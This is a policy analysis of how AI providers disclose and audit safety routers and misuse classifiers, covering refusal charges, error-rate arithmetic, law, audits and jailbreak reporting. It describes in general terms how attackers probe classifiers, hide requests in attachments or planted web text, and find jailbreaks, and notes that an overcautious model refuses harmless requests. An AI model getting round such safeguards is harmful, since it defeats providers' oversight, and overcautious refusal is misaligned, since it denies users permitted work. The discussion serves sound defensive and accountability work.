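Anthropic has tried to make probing more expensive instead of hiding the notices again. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for refusals that arrived before any output, which was fair to users but let attackers test wordings for free. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic resumed charging for these refusals on 24 September 2026 in the biology, frontier development and reasoning extraction categories. It chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them.

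The charge is small for an attacker, and someone using a stolen account pays nothing. A refused request of 400 tokens costs $0.004 at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, so 10,000 failures cost $40, compared with $10,000 in lost accounts in the earlier cost model.

The charge can be larger for an honest user, because it grows with the length of the request. A biologist who attaches 100,000 tokens of research papers pays up to $1 for a refusal, then pays again for the weaker model's answer. Anthropic refunds the extra cost of loading the conversation into the second model, but not the charge for the refusal. If the classifier flags very few honest requests, these charges add little to the average bill, but they fall on people it has already inconvenienced. Refunding users who successfully dispute a flag would be fairer, but someone would have to review the disputes.

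The charge for refusals does not apply to cybersecurity, because penetration testers and intruders ask for much the same things and many honest people would have to pay. The exemption therefore covers the category in which attackers have the most obvious way to make money.

Rate limits slow attackers down. Refused requests in every category count towards them. With a hypothetical limit of 50 requests a minute, 10,000 attempts from one account would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. That delay would stop few attackers, but it gives the provider time to notice the pattern and close the account. Honest users seldom send enough flagged requests to be affected.

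Closing accounts is a stronger measure, but it can also do more damage. If a company resells Claude to 5,000 customers and one of them probes the safeguards, banning the company also cuts off the other 4,999. In October 2026 Anthropic gave such companies a way to identify the customer behind each request, so that Anthropic can restrict one customer instead of the whole company. It also added a field that shows the company whether a customer is restricted or banned.

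Giving only a coarse reason for a refusal is the protection with the fewest drawbacks. The response includes the category, such as `cyber`, but not the score or the phrase that raised it. An attacker whose latest wording has lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.70 sees the same refusal as before. In the tests of RerouteGuard, seeing the score didn't help attackers get past the guard, so hiding it may achieve less than expected, but it also hardly affects honest users.

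It would be more useful to tell honest users which part of their input was flagged. Because the classifiers also read attachments, the administrator can't tell whether the exploit question or the attached log caused the flag. A notice saying "Flagged because of an attached file" would save a lot of guessing. It would also help an attacker who was hiding a request in a file, so a provider might reasonably offer it only to accounts with a good record.

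### What OpenAI and Google have told users

OpenAI's notices for cybersecurity and biology requests work differently from Claude's. In late June 2026, OpenAI said that Codex would tell the user when a request needed additional safety checks. If the request passed, the user would get the answer. Otherwise, they would see "This content can't be shown." While waiting, the user could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models without telling the user.

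OpenAI also described two triggers: the content of the current request or response, and a large number of recent requests that looked risky. After the second, OpenAI might check everything the account sent to its stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to biology or security. Once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, activity in Codex could also slow down a person's ChatGPT conversations. This information was valuable because a programmer whose recipe question took unusually long to answer could work out why.

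By the end of July, OpenAI had replaced the help article with a new version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, which covers ChatGPT as well as Codex and the API but no longer describes the triggers, the checks on whole accounts or the faster model. OpenAI may have wanted a simpler page, or may have decided that describing the triggers helped attackers. Either way, users can now learn less about the system than they could five weeks earlier.

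OpenAI still tells users that seeing a notice does not by itself mean the company has decided they broke the rules. Other providers would do well to say the same, because it makes a false positive somewhat less upsetting without revealing anything about the classifier.

Telling users how to get an exception helps only those who can get one. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a researcher quoted a notice inviting eligible researchers to apply for Trusted Access, and complained that the programme seemed to be available only in the United States or hard for individuals to join. This is one person's impression and may be wrong about the rules.

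OpenAI's errors give developers less information than Claude's refusals. The `cyber_policy` error identifies the subject, but OpenAI's guide to the API's cybersecurity checks describes no equivalent of Claude's fallback marker. OpenAI also checks individual requests from customers who have arranged for it not to store their data, and it warns that an error may arrive partway through an answer.

Errors can have severe consequences. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that sorts GPT-5 requests by risk and emails a warning to organisations whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level. OpenAI can also block an end user's identifier from all future GPT-5 requests, and says it cannot currently unblock individual identifiers. A wrongly blocked chemist would get an unusually clear notice but have no remedy. By contrast, a customer who loses access over cybersecurity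 can ask support to restore it.

According to Google's 2025 documentation, developers using the Gemini API could choose how strictly it filtered harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. The API's responses included a rating of the probability of harm, from negligible to high, which is a rough version of the score that Anthropic withholds. The filters blocked content instead of sending it to another model, and developers could not adjust some protections, such as those for children. The design shows that a provider can publish a coarse score for some subjects without publishing one for bioweapons.

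### Trigger rates and error rates

None of these notices gives the router's error rate. At launch, Anthropic gave a trigger rate of less than 5% of sessions for Fable 5, but many different error rates are compatible with that figure.

Take the full 5% of a million sessions, which makes 50,000 flagged sessions. Suppose 100 of the million are harmful and the classifiers catch 99 of them. Then the share of flags that are correct is:

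99 / 50,000 ≈ 0.2%

The other 49,901 flagged sessions are harmless. Only the 5% comes from Anthropic, as an upper limit, and the rest is invented. If harmful sessions are more common, the same trigger rate gives a very different picture:

| Harmful sessions per million | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Share of harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
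| 100 | 99 | 49,901 | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 40,100 | 19.8% | 4.1% |
| 40,000 | 39,600 | 10,400 | 79.2% | 1.1% |

In every row, the classifiers flag 5% of sessions and catch 99% of the harmful ones. In the first row, 499 in 500 flags are wrong, and 95% of honest sessions go through untouched. A critic could accurately cite the first of these figures and a defender the second, so a provider should publish both.

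The flag rate also depends on whether it is measured per session or per request. If every session contained 20 requests and each had the same independent chance of triggering a flag, a rate of 5% per session would correspond to about 0.26% per request. A person who works in long sessions will see more interruptions per session than one who asks a single question.

A falling trigger rate is just as ambiguous. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that new biology safeguards for Fable 5 had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Suppose these fallbacks fell from 10,000, of which 100 were for dangerous requests, to 1,500. If the new classifier still caught all 100, the share of correct flags rose from 1% to 6.7%, and users got a much better product with no loss of safety. If fallbacks fell by the same proportion for dangerous and harmless requests, it caught only 15 of the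 dangerous ones. The 85% figure alone is consistent with both cases, but the first is much more likely, because Anthropic had spent weeks consulting experts and said the change substantially reduced false positives.

Anthropic evidently has better numbers than these, because it decided which refusals to charge for by comparing false positives across categories. It refers to "low volumes" of false positives when addressing developers, but to the lowest false-positive rates when addressing app users. These descriptions don't quite match, since a category can have a low volume simply because few people ask about the subject. If 1,000 people a day ask honest questions about training frontier models and the classifier flags 100 of them, the volume is tiny, but the false-positive rate is 10%, which is very high.

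A provider also has to say what it counts as a mistake. Fable 5 was designed to send most biology questions to Opus 4.8, so "What is protein?" fell within the topic even though it was harmless. Refusals for reasoning extraction raise the same problem. Anthropic says they usually come from prompts that ask the model to put its reasoning in the output, for example in a scratchpad section. A developer may have written such a prompt template years ago to make answers easier to check, not to copy the model. The published error rate could change greatly depending on whether Anthropic counts such refusals as false positives.

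People can estimate the share of flags that are correct by reviewing a random sample of flagged requests. A provider can estimate how often its classifier flags harmless requests by running it on a large collection that experts have already judged harmless. The rate of missed attacks is harder to measure. In the first row of the table, there is one harmful session among 950,000 unflagged ones, and nobody will find it by sampling. Providers therefore have to estimate this rate with deliberate tests, and the quality of those tests depends on the attacks they include.

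A useful public entry, here with invented figures, might read: "Biology classifier, version 12, October: flagged 31 of 10,000 harmless undergraduate biology questions and 420 of 10,000 harmless questions from virologists." A virologist would learn that the product was a poor choice, while an attacker would learn only that virology is a sensitive subject. A table showing which kinds of attack the classifier misses most often would be far more dangerous to publish and should go only to the people who test the system.

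### When the requests change

Even an honestly reported error rate can become misleading when people start asking about new things. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested how much this affects evaluations of safety routers. Unlike Claude's routers, the ones in the study each choose from a pool of models and try to send every request to the model least likely to give a harmful answer.

Bhatti and Vaddina took their main data from HELM Safety, a public set of test results covering 44 models and 393 prompts in seven categories, one of which is copyright. They trained routers on some of the prompts and tested them on the rest, dividing the prompts in two ways. In a random split, the training prompts include some from every category. In a held-out split, the test prompts come from whole categories left out of training, which is closer to what happens when a new kind of misuse appears.

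| Result | Random split | Whole categories held out |
|---|---|---|
| How well the router's predictor separates harmful from harmless answers | 0.856 | 0.651 |
| Router compared with the best single model, picked with hindsight | 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points less harm | 3.6 to 8.2 percentage points more harm |

The first row shows the probability that the predictor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A predictor that performed well on familiar categories was only modestly better than chance on new ones.

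The second row depends on which single model the router is compared with. Evaluators usually choose the best one in the pool. If they identify it from the test results, they give it an advantage no real company has, because a company must choose before the requests arrive. For pools of two models with categories held out, the model picked with hindsight gave harmful answers to 18.7% of requests, the router to 22.3%, and the model a company would have picked in advance to 23.0%.

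That slight improvement is weak evidence for routing, because about 98% of it came from choosing a better single model for everything rather than from treating requests differently. On AgentDojo, which tests AI agents against hidden instructions, a perfect router that had to choose before the agent started work could have reduced harm by at most two percentage points.

The effect was much weaker on the other six sets of safety tests, and only three of the seven met the criterion that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance. Much of the effect on this set came from the 100 copyright prompts. Without them, the disadvantage of picking a single model in advance, compared with the random split, fell from 4.1 percentage points to 1.1 for pairs of models. The size of the effect also depended on which automated judge decided whether answers were harmful.

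The study gives a good reason to ask how a provider obtained an error rate. A classifier trained and tested on the same kinds of biology questions may do much worse when a new laboratory technique becomes popular. The study doesn't measure how often a misuse classifier flags honest people, though, so nobody should apply its percentages to Claude or ChatGPT. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend that evaluators name the groups they held out and publish the result for each request. For a misuse classifier, that could show attackers where the boundary lies, so publishing results by group is probably the better compromise.

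They also found that, of the 44 models, the one with the lowest rate of harmful answers refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. So a provider that publishes only how well its system blocks misuse can make an overcautious system look excellent.

They also found a possible drawback to naming models. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read. When the attackers knew which model they faced, they could choose a disguise that suited it, and GPT-5.4 visibly recognised the trick in 3.0% of cases, down from 22.6%. No other model's rate fell. But someone who plants text on a web page doesn't receive the notice that goes to the customer, which is a modest argument for reporting the model with each answer instead of publishing a complete routing table in advance.

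### What the law entitles users to know

Consumer-deception law applies most directly to safety routers, because it covers what companies lead customers to believe about almost any product. In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading statements about a product's main characteristics. It also prohibits omitting important information if the omission is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise make, such as buying a subscription. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the commission asks whether a claim or omission would mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice.

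A provider faces little legal risk under these rules if it describes the fallback before the sale and labels every affected answer. The risk is serious if it displays the name of an expensive model while a cheaper one answers, whatever its reason for switching. Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have been a harder case. Anthropic had disclosed it on page 13 of a long technical document, but small print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading impression. However, Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect only 0.03% of traffic, so a court might doubt that it mattered to the average buyer. The laboratories most likely to notice it would also have had trouble using the EU directive, which protects consumers and not businesses. They would have had to rely on their contracts or on other rules about misleading advertising.

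Consumer law is a good basis for demanding that providers accurately disclose which topics trigger routing and notify users when it happens. It gives little support for demanding routing thresholds, since customers can know what the product does without them.

Most of the disclosure rules in the EU's Digital Services Act offer only an analogy for safety routing. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store material for their users, to give reasons when they remove or demote a user's material or suspend an account because of it. The service must explain the facts and the rule it relied on, say whether it used automated means, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. A router that sends a question to Opus 4.8 doesn't remove or demote anything the user has posted, and the model's answer isn't the user's material either.

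A suspended account is closer to the cases Article 17 covers. If a chatbot counts as a hosting service because it stores conversations and files, a user suspended for what they typed could be entitled to an explanation. That classification is open to argument and depends on what the product does. The article also exempts deceptive bulk commercial material, such as spam. Lawmakers thus accepted that notices can help bad actors, but they wrote a narrow exception instead of letting platforms keep all their decisions secret.

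Article 27 of the same act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, which decide what users see first. Platforms must explain in plain language which criteria matter most and why, but they don't have to publish their code. This too is an analogy, because choosing a model to write an answer isn't the same as ranking other people's posts, but it suggests a sensible level of detail for routers. A provider would explain which topics and kinds of account signal affect routing, and which models a request is likely to be sent to.

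The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) partly covers routers. The flags and risk scores that providers attach to identifiable people's accounts are probably personal data, which users can ask to see. The right to an explanation is narrower. Under Article 15, a person can demand meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but this duty clearly applies only when no human is meaningfully involved and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

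One answer from a slightly weaker model is unlikely to qualify. Losing access for a week might qualify if the user is a freelance security tester who can't work without it. OpenAI says it restricts individual end users of its API over cybersecurity after human review and warnings. Those decisions would fall outside the rule if the reviewer has real power to change the outcome. Assigning an adult to the teenage version of ChatGPT might also qualify, but a significant effect would probably be hard to show if the adult can quickly prove their age.

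Where the right does apply, a company can't defeat it just by calling the system a trade secret. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data to produce the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that it might help to tell a person how the outcome would have changed if their data had been different.

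For a wrongly suspended security tester, that could mean explaining that three flagged requests in one week led to the suspension and that two would not have. The tester needs this explanation to avoid another mistake, but an attacker could use it to stay below the limit. The Court dealt with a similar conflict over trade secrets by requiring the company to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling didn't concern security secrets, for which EU countries can also pass specific restrictions under the GDPR, but it rejected the idea that a company may decide by itself how much to disclose.

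## Disclosure to auditors, vetted researchers and governments

If a detail is too risky to publish, a provider can show it to someone who can test it and publish the conclusion. The public might then learn, for example, that a biology classifier flags 4 in 1,000 harmless questions, but not what threshold it uses. Whether anyone should believe that figure depends on what the tester saw, who chose them, what they were free to say, and what the provider did about any faults.

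### What government testers have received

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both bodies received early versions of the company's classifiers, along with models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. They also received information about the architecture, a record of known weaknesses, the detailed content policy and live access to the classifiers' scores. Anthropic doesn't mention sharing exact thresholds, but a tester who sees both the scores and the decisions can work out the thresholds.

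OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes similar access for AISI, which began testing the company's biology safeguards in May 2025. AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards so that AISI could attack the others separately, and disabled account bans, which are by far the largest expense in the earlier cost model. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

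The testers found serious faults. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the weakness. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed its product settings, enforcement and classifiers in response. AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end, and that anyone developing a universal attack would have set off many flags.

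These accounts also offer some evidence that secrecy slows attackers. Anthropic says its documents let testers concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". OpenAI says AISI found some failures that malicious users without its access would have struggled to find. That is a good reason to give the material to testers but keep it from the public. The accounts don't show how much each item helped, because the testers received documents, scores and unprotected models together.

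The companies wrote most of this public record themselves. OpenAI gives examples of what it fixed but doesn't say how many of AISI's reports it left unresolved. Neither company publishes the success rate of attacks on its classifiers before and after the repairs.

After the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to share any new safeguard it builds in response to a significant jailbreak, so that officials can arrange independent tests. Both promises are voluntary. A government can also be secretive, as the order against Fable 5 showed.

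### How much access does an audit need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors should be able to examine a model's weights and internal activity, and to read documents about how the company built and tested it. Auditors who can only send queries and read the answers may miss flaws, and often can't explain those they find.

The argument applies strongly to routers, because an auditor with only query access has the same problems as the outsiders described in the section on detection. Each further kind of access lets the auditor answer a question that queries can't.

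| Access | What the auditor can find out about a router |
|---|---|
| Queries only | How often harmless questions produce a notice |
| Scores, and a switch that turns the safeguard off | How close harmless questions come to a flag, and how much the safeguard weakens an answer |
| Classifier weights | Which wordings get past the classifier, without the cost of sending each one to the service |
| Code, settings and logs | Whether the service ever acts without a notice |

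The switch alone would solve the worst problem in detecting silent degradation, which is that outsiders have no normal answers to compare against. The last row matters most for accountability and requires no access to the main model's weights.

Rules about access tend to focus on the model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators should get access including the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). An evaluator with that version can learn what Fable 5 would do without its router, but would also need the classifiers to learn how the router decides.

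Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI propose in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies test each model both with and without its safeguards. They illustrated the idea with four models. They had no unprotected versions, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to pass the safety filters, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often the model complied.

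GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but answered fewer questions correctly. Knowledge scores alone would not have distinguished o1 from GPT-4o, and refusals alone would not have distinguished it from Gemini. The models are old now, and Bowen and colleagues chose their risk thresholds arbitrarily, but the comparison shows why both tests are necessary.

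A router needs a third test, of the fallback model. The earlier formula for benchmark scores also works for dangerous tasks:

share completed = (1 − r) × a + r × b

Here r is the share of dangerous tasks that the classifiers catch, a is the main model's success rate on the tasks they miss, and b is the fallback model's success rate on the tasks they catch. In an invented example, the classifiers catch 95% of dangerous tasks and the main model completes 60% of the rest. If the fallback model completes 2% of the tasks it receives, the whole service completes 4.9% of dangerous tasks. If the fallback model completes 40%, the service completes 41%, even though the classifiers catch the same share. A provider that reports only r leaves out a and b, which are also needed to calculate the service's overall success rate on dangerous tasks.

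These results don't all have to be public. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies and setting a minimum standard for what they tell everyone else.

### Bounties and legal protection for researchers

Many people who find jailbreaks don't work for a government or an auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic pay some of them to report faults through bug bounty programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, object to the terms. To report a jailbreak that concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher has to be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the report by criteria that the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers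 even jailbreaks that it has already fixed.

Keeping a jailbreak secret protects the public until the company fixes it. After that, secrecy mostly protects the company's reputation, although an old jailbreak may still hint at weaknesses in the new classifier. The confidentiality agreements don't make clear whether a researcher may warn a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model.

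Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open than its biology programme. Reports are unpaid, but anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, publish the finding after coordinating the date with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the US government after the suspension, since the biology programme deals with risks at least as severe.

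Other providers often have no route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Both critics have a professional interest here. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers. But the terms they quote come from the companies themselves.

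Researchers who test a service without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections. A company would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would also promise not to suspend their accounts for that research. The second promise is harder to make because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Independent reviewers could approve researchers in advance, so that the company wouldn't decide who gets to evaluate it.

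For router research, protection from account bans matters more than protection from legal action. A team that sends 5,000 borderline security questions to measure false positives may lose its account long before it faces any legal threat. A registered research account would exempt the team from such bans while the provider kept them for everyone else, and the provider could still cut off a team that went beyond its approved plan.

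### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak, a wording that gets past the classifiers of three companies. Today the researcher might have to sign one company's agreement, email another and give up on reporting it to the third. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would take a single report, check the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak by a public standard, and notify all affected companies and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, the researcher could publish, and the clearinghouse would release figures on how many jailbreaks it had received and how quickly each company had fixed them.

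Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center has accepted reports of flaws in ordinary software and passed them to the companies concerned. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. FLARE-AI still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

A shared deadline is difficult to set because one company may need a week for a repair and another two months. Waiting for the slower company rewards delay, but publishing sooner exposes its users. On the deadline, the clearinghouse could publish the general finding and name the companies that had made repairs, but withhold the working prompt. The clearinghouse would also hold a collection of jailbreaks that still work, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It should probably store the most dangerous jailbreaks separately and delete those it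 no longer needs.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (no added danger) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor adds up scores for the four criteria Anthropic proposed in June, and may then raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that lets a model find a flaw every scanner already detects scores zero, even if the same result would have been severe years earlier. The scale would help a clearinghouse sort its reports, but because it measures danger, it can't grade a report that a router blocks too much. Someone who discovers that a classifier flags harmless questions in Portuguese would still have no independent body to send the evidence to.

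The routes described so far differ most in what people may say afterwards.

| Route | What testers see | Who chooses them | What they may publish | What happens to a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI, 2025 | Architecture, prototypes, unprotected models; scores at Anthropic | Governments and companies, by agreement | The companies published the main accounts | The company repairs it, and the testers may try again |
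| Weapons-related bounties | The target model, but not the grading criteria | The company | Nothing without consent | The company grades it |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity programme | Fable 5 as customers see it | Open to anyone | The finding, after agreeing a date | Anthropic reviews it |
| Proposed clearinghouse | Whatever the researcher already has | Open after an identity check | A general account after the deadline | Every affected company hears at once |

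### The law on reports and audits

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, comes closest to requiring confidential disclosure of a safety router. The code is optional, because a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The underlying rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

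A company that signs the code's safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The report lists the topics that the model should refuse and describes every safety measure and its limitations. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires. On request, the company must also describe the safeguards in detail and explain how the software components fit together. The public gets a summary, from which the company can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

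The code lists filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure, so it clearly covers the classifiers for bioweapons questions. It is less certain that it covers ChatGPT's routing of distressed users. A company has to consider public mental health, but it would have to describe the router as a safeguard only if it concluded that the risk was systemic. The code does not cover a rule that sends customers to a cheaper model after they reach a usage limit.

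The code also protects outside evaluators who test a model after its release. The company must publish its criteria for choosing them and can't retaliate against those who follow the rules. It can delay publication of their findings for at most 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk or there is an equally exceptional reason. Under the weapons-related bounties, by contrast, researchers may have to keep their findings confidential indefinitely.

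California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to test their safeguards (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). With each new model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to involve any.

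SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Safeguards that stop a model from helping with biological weapons fit that definition well. Cybersecurity routing fits less well, because the definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but many of the requests a router blocks come from a person directing the attack.

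Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. These rules are a sensible model for router documentation. With a note such as "We removed two thresholds because attackers could use them", readers can judge the reason for a redaction, which they couldn't do if the provider left the passage out silently.

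In September 2026, California added two laws on AI auditing, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI models. It takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. A provider could ask a registered auditor to examine its router, but SB 813 doesn't require this.

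New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it mainly covers severe risks from the most advanced models, so it is a better basis for asking about bioweapons classifiers than about how ChatGPT responds to grief. Illinois has taken up frontier AI safety in SB 315. OpenAI wants a federal system that draws on the state laws, puts the national government in charge of testing and strengthens CAISI.

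| Rule | Status | Does it reach routing logic? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Rules apply from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Yes, for safeguards against systemic risks |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | In summary, for safeguards against catastrophic risks |
| SB 813 | Takes effect January 2027 | Only if a provider volunteers for an assessment that covers it |
| AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No, it regulates the auditors |
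| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Probably in summary, for severe risks |

None of these rules clearly requires an independent check of a provider's false-positive rate. They deal with large-scale harm, not with problems like a chemistry teacher repeatedly getting a weaker model.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Companies promised more outside scrutiny in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. Either promise could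 cover a router if the company lets the evaluators or auditor examine the router's code and logs as well as the company's models.

An auditor that the provider pays has a reason to be lenient. If one firm reports that a classifier flags 8% of harmless biology questions, the provider may replace it the next year with a firm known for more favorable reports. The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. That clearly excludes a subsidiary, but it is less clear whether it excludes a small firm that earns most of its income from one provider.

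Anthropic has proposed rules of its own, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would read the unredacted risk report and publish a review that says, among other things, whether the redactions were appropriate. That would make it much harder to use security as an excuse for redactions, because the evaluator could say publicly that a redacted passage contained nothing dangerous. The evaluator would still have to keep details such as the model's architecture confidential.

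The proposal lets the developer choose any qualified evaluator. A regulator could instead assign auditors from a register like California's and pay them from a fee that all large providers share. Providers would object that an assigned auditor may understand their system poorly, which is a fair concern in a field with few experts. A compromise would let the provider choose from several qualified firms but require a contract of several years, so that the provider couldn't drop an auditor over one unfavorable report.

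### Leaks

Each person who sees confidential details of a safety router adds to the risk of a leak. If each had a hypothetical, independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the overall risk would be about 5% with five people and 39% with fifty. It therefore makes sense to show details to fewer people when a leak would do more damage. A leaked description of the architecture would probably help attackers a little, while leaked classifier weights would help them much more.

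Auditors seldom need a copy of the weights, because they can run tests on the provider's own computers and leave with only the results. Governments and large security firms also handle secrets more valuable than a classifier. The risk of leaks is therefore a better reason to conduct audits carefully than to refuse them, though it is also a reason not to give hundreds of researchers the most sensitive access at once.

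### Findings that go out of date

An audit of a classifier can be out of date by the time anyone reads it. If the audit takes three months and the provider updates the classifier every three weeks, the published report describes a system about four versions old. The provider can truthfully answer any criticism by saying that it has since changed the classifier.

A standing test would solve most of this. The auditor writes a private collection of harmless questions and runs it automatically on every new version. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the false-positive rate has doubled from 0.5% to 1%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs this many questions for each version:

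(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

A computer can send that many short questions in an afternoon. The auditor has to keep the questions private and replace some regularly, or the provider could train the classifier to pass the test. Evaluators who work inside the company could run the test before each release and see changes that would never appear in a yearly report.

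### Publishing retired safeguards

Once a provider has replaced a safeguard, it has less security reason to hide the details. It could promise to publish them after a delay, say a year, so that outsiders can eventually check what the auditors told them. Auditors also have a reason to be careful if they know that others will see the evidence later.

A new classifier probably shares some of its predecessor's weaknesses, so publishing details of the old version could help people attack the new one. Before publishing, the provider should have testers try the old version's known jailbreaks on the current one, and should wait if many still work. It could release topic definitions and error rates early and the architecture later, and might never release the weights.

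Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5 would be a good first case. Anthropic could publish how much worse the safeguard made the affected answers. This would tell customers what they had received, and it would help few attackers because the company dropped the safeguard in June 2026. Anthropic could keep private how the safeguard recognised the subject, since it may still use some of that method for the visible fallback.

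### Users who still can't contest a decision

Auditors measure how the whole system performs, so they can report that a classifier is right 99.5% of the time without helping the people it gets wrong. A penetration tester who wrongly loses an account, for example, still needs someone to review that account.

An independent reviewer could check a disputed routing decision without revealing the routing logic. The reviewer would see the score, the account signals and the conversation, with the user's permission, and would tell the user only whether the decision stands. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a similar process for researchers who dispute a jailbreak's grade. An expert would decide, overruling the expert would require approval from the company's leaders, and the company would publish how often that happened.

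Reviewing every disputed fallback would be impractical. If 1,000 users a day each disputed one and each review took ten minutes, the work would take 21 full-time staff. A provider could guarantee an individual review for suspensions and long restrictions, and have the auditor examine a random sample of the disputed fallbacks. A user whose chemistry question was misrouted would still get no individual review, but a pattern of such mistakes would show up in the sample.

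### What an audit of a safety router should check

| Check | What the auditor needs | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Do the stated topics match the real triggers? | Published topics, test questions, permission to send them | Share flagged in each topic |
| Who bears the errors? | Harmless questions from different groups and languages | False-positive rates by group |
| Does the service act without telling users? | Code, settings, complete logs, a switch for each safeguard | Number and kind of undisclosed interventions |
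| What has changed? | Dated versions and the reasons for each change | A public log without exploitable details |

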